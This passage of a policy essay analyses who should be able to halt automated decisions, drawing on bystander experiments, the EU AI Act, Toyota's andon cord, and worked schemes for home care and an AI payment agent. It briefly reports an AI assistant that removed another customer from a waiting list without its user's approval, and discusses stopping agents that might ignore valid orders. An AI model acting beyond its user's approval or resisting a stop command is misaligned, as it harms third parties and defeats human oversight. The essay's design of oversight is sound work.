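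The adjustment can reverse the ranking of the rules. In one worked example, good and bad projects have gains and losses of the same size, and more than half of the projects are good. Assessors in the hierarchy then reject a project only if it can't be good. The second assessor removes more bad projects without losing any good ones, so the hierarchy does better than the polyarchy. If error rates were fixed, the polyarchy would do better when the share of good projects was large enough.

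Real caseworkers are seldom that certain, but the example suggests that an any-one rule works best when each holder objects only for a strong reason, such as two wage entries with the same employer, date and amount. It also means that an objection rate measured with one caseworker may not hold when two more are added.

### Waiting for somebody else

Holders may also fail to act because each expects another to do it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes this as a game. Everyone in a group of n people gains b if at least one of them acts, but whoever acts loses c, which is smaller than b. Each person would rather act than have nobody act, but would most like someone else to do it.

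Suppose everyone acts with the same probability. They will leave the matter to chance only if acting and waiting are equally attractive. Acting yields b − c. Waiting yields b, unless none of the others acts. The two are equal when the chance that none of the others acts is c/b. Since there are n − 1 others, each person must stay passive with probability (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)), and the chance that all n stay passive is

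(c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

If acting costs a fifth of the benefit, so that c/b = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Holders | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 20 | 8% | 18% |

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer at all, even though individuals volunteered less often in them. In theory, each extra holder should instead make it more likely that nobody stops the action, which would be a serious objection to having several holders.

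Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested bigger groups. She offered 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia €10 each if anyone in their group volunteered. Volunteering cost €5 or €8. In groups of three, somebody volunteered 67% of the time at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. The theory predicts lower rates for groups of 15, about 52% and 21%, but every group of 15 or more had a volunteer. There were only 16 such groups, so the true rate could be somewhat below 100%, though hardly as low as the theory predicts.

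Delay may be a more realistic worry than complete inaction. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) reports an experiment in which a "victim" lost money every second until a bystander paid to stop the loss. Most bystanders who were alone with the victim helped at once. When there were two bystanders, most waited several seconds, apparently hoping the other would pay, and when there were four, they waited longer.

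Even so, victims in the larger groups got help sooner and more often. About 30% of the participants never helped anyone, and a victim's only potential helper might be one of them. The chance that four people chosen at random would all be non-helpers is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. This is a good reason for the agency not to rely on a single holder, however carefully it chooses her.

These laboratory results probably overstate how well large groups would do at a benefits agency. Participants knew exactly how much the victim was losing, so they had no doubt the victim needed help. Psychologists also attribute passivity to the fear of looking foolish and to people's habit of taking others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Both could easily keep people from acting on a doubtful wage record.

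### What the bystander studies measured

The best-known evidence on this subject comes from psychology. Interest grew after reports that almost 40 neighbours had watched the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese without calling the police, though researchers later found no evidence for so many passive witnesses. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané ran an experiment in which an assistant faked a seizure. Participants were less likely to report it when they believed more people were present.

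As Kopányi-Peuker points out, each of Darley and Latané's groups contained only one real participant, and the others were assistants. The experiment therefore shows how the presence of others affects one person, but not how often a victim in a real group would go without help. *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), the study of surveillance footage by Richard Philpot and colleagues that Perez cites, comes closer to answering that second question. It found that somebody intervened in nine out of ten conflicts.

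Both findings can be true, because a victim can usually get help even when each bystander is unlikely to give it. If ten people see a fight and each has a one-in-five chance of stepping in, somebody will do so 89% of the time. But street fights are loud and hard to misread, and bystanders can see whether anyone else has stepped in. Three officials who receive the same file in separate offices can't see whether another has objected unless the agency shows them.

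Under the any-one rule, adding holders does harm only if it makes each of them much more reluctant to object. One holder who objects to 50% of wrong actions catches as many as three who each object to about 21%, so adding two colleagues still helps if each person's rate stays above 21%.

Rules that require agreement are much more sensitive to each holder's rate. If that rate falls from 50% to 30%, the any-one rule still catches 66% of wrong actions, but two-of-three drops from 50% to 22%, and all-three from 12.5% to 3%. However, a holder who knows that her objection can't succeed without a colleague's might be less inclined to leave it to the colleague. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment in which people volunteered more readily when the group needed more volunteers, but the choices were hypothetical and participants weren't paid for them, so this is weak support for an agreement rule.

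### When one holder has more reason to act

Diekmann's formula assumes that acting has the same burden and benefit for everyone. If acting is less of a burden for one person, or benefits her more, the others can leave it to her, and she may realise that it is up to her.

*Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) tested this with 252 students. One player could steal 50 units from each of two or five others, and any victim could pay to get everybody's money back. When paying cost every victim 25, each was less likely to pay in the larger groups. In other sessions, paying cost one victim 25 and the others 35. The groups came to rely on the victim with the lower cost, without any discussion. At first these victims paid less often in the larger groups, but after some rounds they paid equally often in both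 group sizes.

The same paper describes an earlier field experiment in which people heard someone fall from a ladder. Students were less likely to help if another bystander was there, but trained nurses were not. The nurses presumably knew they could do more for an injured person than the other bystander could.

The claimant bears the loss and can object with a telephone call, so for her c/b might be close to zero. For a caseworker who risks a reprimand and loses nothing if the claimant is evicted, c may exceed b. If so, a purely self-interested caseworker never acts, and adding more of them doesn't make a hold more likely. Most caseworkers are not purely self-interested, but a claimant who can place the hold herself doesn't have to depend on that.

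An agency can also give its officials unequal responsibility. If it names one caseworker as responsible for disputed wage records and gives her time to look at them, her colleagues can still object, but she has no reason to wait for them. There are still several holders, but they don't each have to wonder whether another will act.

### Two people for each face match

The EU AI Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing the faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, and these are among the main uses of the technology.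 The July 2026 amendment postponed the rule, along with the other requirements for this class of high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027.

The rule is a form of prior approval, and a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, because either person can prevent action on a match by declining to confirm it. If both are too busy to confirm the match, or each waits for the other to do it, nothing happens to the person whose face the system matched.

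Suppose a system produces 1,000 matches and only 200 are correct. Each checker confirms 95% of the correct matches and 20% of the false ones. One checker would pass 190 correct matches and 160 false ones, so nearly half of the people facing action would be misidentified. If two independent checkers both had to confirm each match, about 180 correct matches and 32 false ones would pass, and the misidentified share would fall to 15%. For an arrest or a public search, losing about ten correct matches to spare 128 people seems worthwhile.

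Much of that improvement depends on the checkers deciding separately. If the second checker sees the first one's approval and copies it, the deployer pays for two people and still gets 160 false confirmations. Even checkers who can't see each other's answers may make the same mistakes if they look at the same two photographs. Suppose 80 of the false matches are lookalikes who would fool anybody, and each checker makes another 80 mistakes at random among the rest. Two checkers would then pass about 89 false matches instead of 32.

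The Act does little to ensure that the two people differ from each other. Its Recital 73 allows them to come from the same organisation, allows one to be the system's own operator, and suggests that recording their separate checks in the system's logs could be sufficient. A log of two people clicking at different times doesn't prove that either looked carefully. Each may also take less care because the other is checking. The checker has to make the effort of looking carefully, while most of the benefit goes to a stranger, so c/b may be high. If it is 0.8, Diekmann's formula gives a 64% chance that neither person makes the effort.

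A deployer could go beyond what the Act requires by giving the two checkers different evidence. One might compare the photographs while the other, without knowing the first one's conclusion, checks whether the wanted person could have been in that place. If there is time, staff could also ask the person identified for a document before acting, although Article 14(5) gives her no part in the decision.

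## Matching stop rights to role and risk

An agency can set different stop rules for different decisions. Factories, railways and refineries let almost anyone raise an alarm about a running machine, but they vary what the alarm does and who can order a longer stop.

### Toyota's cord

A worker on a Toyota assembly line who notices a defect pulls a rope or pushes a button. This lights a numbered lamp on a large signboard, the andon, and a supervisor hurries to that workstation. The line keeps moving to the next "fixed position", the point where one complete job ends, and stops there only if the two haven't solved the problem. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes Toyota's explanation that the delay gives the supervisor time to help and keeps the workstations in step with one another if the line does stop.

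The line also stops if the supervisor doesn't arrive in time, according to the training firm Gemba Academy. This is probably the most useful feature for anyone designing a stop right, because a supervisor can't override the worker's signal by ignoring it. Once the problem is fixed, a second pull of the cord restarts the line, according to Toyota UK Magazine. On automated lines, the equipment can detect a problem itself, according to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026).

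The evidence that the cord works is mostly testimony. Lean Blog's *Toyota Andon Cords and Buttons* (2014) reports that workers pull it fairly often and that a team leader arrives within seconds, but it doesn't measure the effect on defects. Mark Graban, the consultant who writes the blog, thinks many companies copied the procedure without copying what makes people use it. A worker who pulls the cord is immediately identified with the interruption, while a defect she lets through turns up later, somewhere else. In his view, the system depends on how a supervisor treats a worker who has been wrong twice in a row. This is one consultant's opinion, but it fits the earlier calculation about caseworkers who fear a reprimand.

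### Train alarms and refineries

The alarms on Greater Anglia's trains applied the brakes at once. Perez explains that on current carriages, an alarm applies the brakes only when the train is at a platform. Between stations, the train keeps going, and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where passengers can get off safely.

A passenger who pulls the alarm also needs to know that somebody has heard it. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, an electrical fault filled a carriage with smoke and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. Much the same happened at Clapham Common in 2023, when about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got out on their own. A benefits agency should therefore tell claimants immediately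 when a hold is in place. A claimant who hears nothing may take out a ruinous loan to pay her rent, even though her payments are safe.

California lets any refinery employee recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator can order one. The rule followed a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. An employee may be the first to see a leak, but the operator knows better how an abrupt shutdown would affect the rest of the unit. Perez gives no figures on how often employees recommend shutdowns or how often operators agree, so it is unclear whether the rule has prevented accidents.

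An operator can also misread the danger. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, control-room staff saw high-pressure alarms and blamed a familiar problem with condensation in the pipes. The actual cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. Whoever confirms a stop must be able to interpret the warning.

| System | Who can raise the alarm | What happens at once | If nobody answers |
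|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota's line | Any worker on the line | A supervisor comes, and the line runs on to the fixed position | The line stops |
| Train at a platform | Any passenger | The brakes apply | The train stays at the platform |
| Train between stations | Any passenger | The driver gets an alert | The train continues |
| California refinery | Any employee | The operator gets a recommendation | The unit keeps running |

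### Four design choices

People who know a relevant fact at first hand should be able to trigger a brief hold, and they should need less proof when the hold would do less harm. The claimant can say that she earned her wages only once, and holding her termination for two weeks would do the agency little harm. A supplier who wants to hold somebody else's payment would need a better reason.

Rules for stopping a decision should say who must confirm a longer or wider stop. American public authorities already work under limits of this kind. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. The environmental regulator may issue its own order where a lawsuit is impracticable, but only for up to sixty days. Similarly, a caseworker could hold one termination by herself but need a second person's agreement to hold a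 thousand.

**Who may restart a stopped action, and on what evidence.** Whoever gains from the action shouldn't be able to restart it alone, as the department running Robodebt did. The evidence for restarting should also address the reason for the stop. If the claimant says her employer filed the same wages twice, a reviewer has to establish whether he did, and a general assurance that the software is accurate isn't enough. Anthropic's two withdrawn models returned in stages after the government validated the company's fix. But no law required that sequence, and Perez found no AI instrument that specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence.

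If nobody answers, the best default is the state that does less lasting harm in the meantime. For a subsistence benefit, that usually means continuing to pay, and for a transfer to a suspected fraudster, it means keeping the money where it is. In 1898, crews on London's Metropolitan Railway placed small explosive charges on the track to warn a following train of an obstruction. The rule for drivers was strict: a driver who set one off had to stop, and if he then received no signal, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

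These choices depend on how severe the loss would be, whether anyone could repair it, how much time is left, and what each holder of a stop right knows. The following scheme is one way to combine these factors.

| Situation | Safeguard before the action takes effect | Who can hold it | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss is small, or someone can fully repair it | None | Nobody, but the affected person can have it corrected afterwards | The action stands |
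| The loss would last, and there are days to prevent it | Clear notice to the affected person | She, someone acting for her, or a caseworker | The hold continues |
| The loss would last, and she may be unable to object | Someone speaks to her first | The same people | The action doesn't begin |
| The loss would last, and the action takes seconds | An automatic check | Staff, who can extend or end the automatic hold | Suspicious actions stay on hold |

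### Recent proposals

Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, proposes a "Right-to-Act" protocol, which blocks an action unless it meets every required condition. Let Cᵢ(a) equal 1 if action a meets condition i, and 0 if it doesn't. The system allows the action only if

Cᵢ(a) = 1 for every i

Otherwise it defers the action, passes it to someone more senior or asks for more information. Lavi contrasts this with a weighted score, which allows an action if

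w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ ≥ θ

where each x is a signal, each w its weight and θ the pass mark. In his invented example, a platform's software wants to suspend an account. Repeated flags, a suspicious history and a confident model push the score over the pass mark, although nobody has checked whether someone else had taken over the user's device. If that check is a required condition, the other signals can't make up for its absence.

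Lavi proves that a score can allow something that a required condition would block. The result is modest, because a score can also be just as strict. If four yes-or-no signals are worth one point each and the pass mark is four, the score gives the same answers as four required conditions. But his practical point is good, since an agency can't tell from a model's confidence whether the claimant received her letter.

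Too many conditions would block many sound actions. If each of ten conditions wrongly fails for 5% of sound actions, independently of the others, the protocol blocks 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of them. Lavi doesn't explain how to choose the conditions, and the protocol doesn't specify who may end a deferral. The protocol is best suited to checking a few facts that a program can verify reliably.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, recommends that the operators who check decisions have "stop-the-line" authority over an entire system, without risk of reprisal, when they suspect a systemic problem. More than one person should independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, with a documented way to break ties. Operators should also have a maximum workload for each shift and face occasional planted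 errors. These measures address much of what went wrong in the Polish job centres. But the checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, and it doesn't cover who may restart a system. It recommends accessible appeals for affected people, but not that an appeal suspend the decision.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) mainly addresses organisations that run agents. In May 2026 it advised them to decide who can stop an agent before deploying it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The people responsible should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene", according to the guidance, which New Business reprinted. The NCSC issued interim advice in August. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, explains that an organisation should first decide how much autonomy the agent needs, and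 apply stronger controls the more freely it acts. A named person should be responsible for the agent and able to halt it immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The agent's instructions should also state when it must stop and seek approval, DIGIT reports.

This is sensible advice for limiting damage, but an organisation that follows it still judges risk by its own tolerance, and the person who bears the loss may be an outsider. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) described an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. It removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and couldn't put the customer back. The loss was trivial, but the same could happen on a waiting list for surgery.

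Perez would give public authorities an emergency power over the companies that supply an agent's infrastructure, such as cloud firms and the services that carry its requests to its tools. An authority could order them to interrupt a particular activity if necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. The order would have to state its reasons, limit disruption to other users, and specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them. It would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary, and those affected could have it reviewed promptly. The orders against Anthropic and the deepwater drillers would have been better if they had followed these rules. Perez also wants something outside the agent to authenticate stop commands, so that the agent can't obey an impostor or decide to ignore a valid order.

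For smaller cases, his most useful proposal is a legally required delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect, for selected actions, with exceptions where delay is dangerous. He would also require a regulator to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline when a deployer provides credible evidence that a system should stop. He doesn't propose the same duty when the evidence comes from people the system affects. Under the AI Act, regulators need only take their complaints into account. A hospital could therefore force a regulator to decide whether a faulty system should stop, but its patients could not.

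California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make those decisions. A Texas law in force since September 2025 bars firms that review insurance claims from using an automated system to make all or part of a decision to refuse care on those grounds, though they may use one for administrative work and fraud detection. The state's insurance commissioner may audit their use of these systems.

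Both laws require prior approval only for refusals. Software can therefore approve care quickly but cannot refuse it on its own, which makes sense because a wrong refusal would harm the patient more than a wrong approval. The laws rightly require a physician to review refusals, but that physician may work for the insurer and have hundreds of files to sign. Patients also need the reviewer to have enough time and independence to disagree with the software.

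### Ending a disabled man's home care

Suppose a man with multiple sclerosis receives 25 hours of home care a week from a public agency. Carers lift him from bed into his wheelchair every morning. An assessor records that he can make this move on his own, because he once managed it while she steadied him. The agency's software uses her form to classify him as ineligible and schedules his care to end in fourteen days.

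The practical deadline is day 10, when the company that employs his carers assigns them to other people. It might need weeks to replace them, and a fall or a pressure sore in the meantime could permanently harm him. Since he may also be too ill to object, the agency should allocate stop rights as follows.

| Role | What they can do | When | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent advocate, or the man himself | Postpone the end of his care by 14 days, by telephone and without proof | The advocate contacts him by day 3, and either can place the hold until day 10 | One hold for each decision |
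| Caseworker | Place the same hold for any doubt she can explain | She reads the file by day 5 and can act until day 10 | She can't lift a hold |
| Clinician whom the agency's budget managers can't dismiss | End the hold, extend it once by 14 days, or cancel the termination | She visits him by day 21 and decides by day 24 | She must give written reasons about the disputed fact |
| Auditor who reports to the legislature | Hold every termination that may contain the same error, for 14 days | Within two working days of finding a pattern | A second auditor must agree |
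| The software's provider | Stop the software from issuing new terminations | It acts and tells every affected agency on the day it finds a defect | It can't end anyone's care or lift a hold |

If nobody has spoken to the man by day 7, the fourteen days restart when somebody does. If the clinician hasn't decided by day 24, the termination lapses and the agency must start over. These defaults keep his care in place when people are busy.

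Each person's role fits what they know. The man knows whether he can stand. His advocate can speak for him, and he can dismiss the advocate. The caseworker can compare this year's form with last year's, and the clinician can watch him try to get out of bed. An auditor can notice that forty people who supposedly recovered had the same assessor. The provider can see the same fault at other agencies, but each agency has to pause the terminations it has already issued.

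Suppose two more weeks of care cost 1,200 and the clinician's visit costs 150. A wrongful termination causes 30,000 of lasting harm, and a visit catches 90% of errors. If p is the chance that the termination is wrong, a hold is worthwhile when p × 0.9 × 30,000 > 1,350, or when p is above 5%. An objection from someone who knows whether he can stand should usually indicate a chance of error above 5%. At the earlier average error rate of 4%, holding every termination would cost slightly more than it saves.

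A stop could still be missed. Suppose the man is in hospital with an infection when the letter arrives. The advocate leaves a voicemail, which the caseworker records as contact. The man's care ends on day 14, and on day 16 the hospital sends him home to an empty house, even though everyone has met the deadlines on paper. To prevent this, the agency should count only a conversation with the man as contact and have the caseworker note what he said. It also needs a way to repair the mistake, such as letting any treating doctor order two weeks of emergency care. That would cost more than a hold, because the agency would have to find temporary carers.

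Now suppose the assessment was right. He has recovered from his last relapse but places a hold because he is frightened of the next. The clinician visits on day 20, sees him get up without help, and ends the hold on day 22. His care stops on day 28. The false stop has cost the agency 1,350, and somebody on the waiting list has waited two weeks longer. He shouldn't have to repay anything, since he didn't lie. The clinician could also address his fear by arranging for his care to resume quickly after a relapse.

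An auditor's mistake would cost much more. If she misreads a harmless change in the form and holds 200 correct terminations, the extra care costs 240,000, so she needs a colleague's agreement and her hold expires. If the error is real, the terminations should resume only after the provider has corrected the software and the auditors have tested it on the files it got wrong and on a fresh sample.

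### A thousand payments in ten seconds

A city council has an AI agent that pays its suppliers. At five o'clock on Friday it will send 1,000 payments averaging 2,000 each, or 2 million in all, within ten seconds. Nobody can read even one of them in that time, so an automatic hold has to stop the payments until a person can review them.

The council's payment program, which the agent can't alter, holds the whole batch for ten minutes. It identifies 940 payments to accounts the council has paid before, in the usual amounts, and 60 to new or changed accounts. A finance officer receives the totals. If she does nothing, the program releases the 940 after ten minutes. The other 60 stay on hold until she has phoned each supplier, using the number in the original contract because a fraudster could have supplied a new one. She can release payments up to 10,000 herself, but a colleague has to check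 larger ones separately.

Suppose three of the 60 are fraudulent and each call costs 15. The calls cost 900 and save 6,000 if they expose all three frauds. Calling all 1,000 suppliers would save the same amount but cost 15,000. The ten-minute hold on the whole batch costs almost nothing, because nobody has to do anything unless the totals look wrong.

Others have smaller roles. A supplier whose email has been hacked can ask for a hold on payments to itself, but can't release a hold, since the caller might be the hacker. The agent's provider can cut the agent off, but that doesn't remove payments already in the queue. The council's bank can delay a suspicious payment until the fourth business day.

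In one missed stop, the bank's confirmation of the first batch arrives late, so the agent assumes the batch has failed and sends it again. The program checks each payment separately, finds 940 familiar accounts and normal amounts, and lets the batch through. The officer has gone home, and ten minutes later the council has paid 1.88 million twice. Most suppliers return the money, but one goes bankrupt before repaying it. As well as checking individual payments, the program should hold any batch that would take the day's total above, say, 2.5 million until two officers release it.

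A false stop could be just as mundane. A cleaning company changes banks, so the program holds its payment of 9,000. Nobody telephones until Monday, so the company can't pay its twelve cleaners that weekend. The check worked properly, but the council ran the batch when nobody was there to answer. It could send payments on Tuesday mornings instead, at no extra cost. If an officer can't reach a supplier in time, the program could also pay the last account the council verified. The money would then reach the right company, or normally come back if the account had closed.

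After a confirmed fraud, the agent shouldn't send more payments to changed accounts until a security officer has found out how it got the false details. The finance officer shouldn't decide alone when those payments resume, because suppliers are demanding their money from her. The council could then restart with ten small payments and check that they reached the right accounts.

### Cost, misclassification and split actions

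Both schemes need staff, and large agencies make many decisions. Suppose the care agency ends 10,000 people's care each year and 8% of them place a hold. Those 800 holds cost 1.08 million. If one in five of these terminations is wrong, clinician visits catch 144 errors and prevent 4.32 million of harm. A clinician who makes four visits a day can see all 800 people in 200 working days, so the agency needs one full-time clinician.

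A faulty software update could produce 800 objections in a month. The clinician couldn't visit everyone, and the terminations she didn't reach would lapse. This would be expensive, but it would give the agency a strong reason to fix its software. The EDPS similarly advises against using a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm. The agency might instead press the clinician to decide each case in five minutes, which is a good reason for a workload limit and planted errors.

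A harder problem is that the agency pays the 1.08 million while hospitals and disabled people get most of the benefit. If the legislature doesn't fund the holds, the agency may pay for them by cutting someone else's care. Better administration can reduce that cost but not eliminate it.

A deployer may also put an action in the wrong category, by mistake or to save money. In guidance that ASD published in May 2026, the NCSC and its partner agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but it is difficult to tell which tasks those are. Dave Chismon of the NCSC has called for more research on how to prove that supedly low-risk actions really are low-risk, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. The agency's framework for rating defensive actions, which ITPro also describes, often places advice to a human in the lowest category.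 That is reasonable when an expert checks the advice, but it would have been wrong for the Polish job centres, where advisers changed the software's classification so rarely that its advice was in effect the decision.

Deployers should therefore classify an action by its usual result and by the worst outcome the agent's access allows. By that test, any agent that could reach the PocketOS access token was high-risk, however routine its task. An affected person should be able to challenge the classification when she places a hold, and the hold should remain in place until someone decides the challenge. Auditors could also sample the actions that deployers rated as low-risk, since people are least likely to notice mistakes there.

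Even a correct classification fails if a deployer can split one large action into several small ones. Suppose the home-care scheme applies only to cuts of more than 20%. The agency could make five successive cuts of 15% to the man's 25 hours, leaving him with about 11 hours and no right to a hold. The scheme should therefore measure each cut against the hours he had at his last independent review. The second cut would then bring the total reduction to 28% and trigger the scheme. The council's program should also add up payments to each recipient over a month. Otherwise, someone could divide an invoice for 50,000 into six payments that a single officer can release. These rules don't require proof of motive, which matters because software often divides work into steps for legitimate technical reasons.

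Splitting is harder to detect when several organisations each take one step. The affected person may be the only one who sees the whole effect, so she should be able to place a hold based on her total loss, even if each step was small. But a company could also spread a large gain over many people. If its agent wrongly charges a million customers 5 each, it takes 5 million, and few of them will bother to call. Only someone who can see all the accounts, such as an auditor or a regulator, is likely to stop that.
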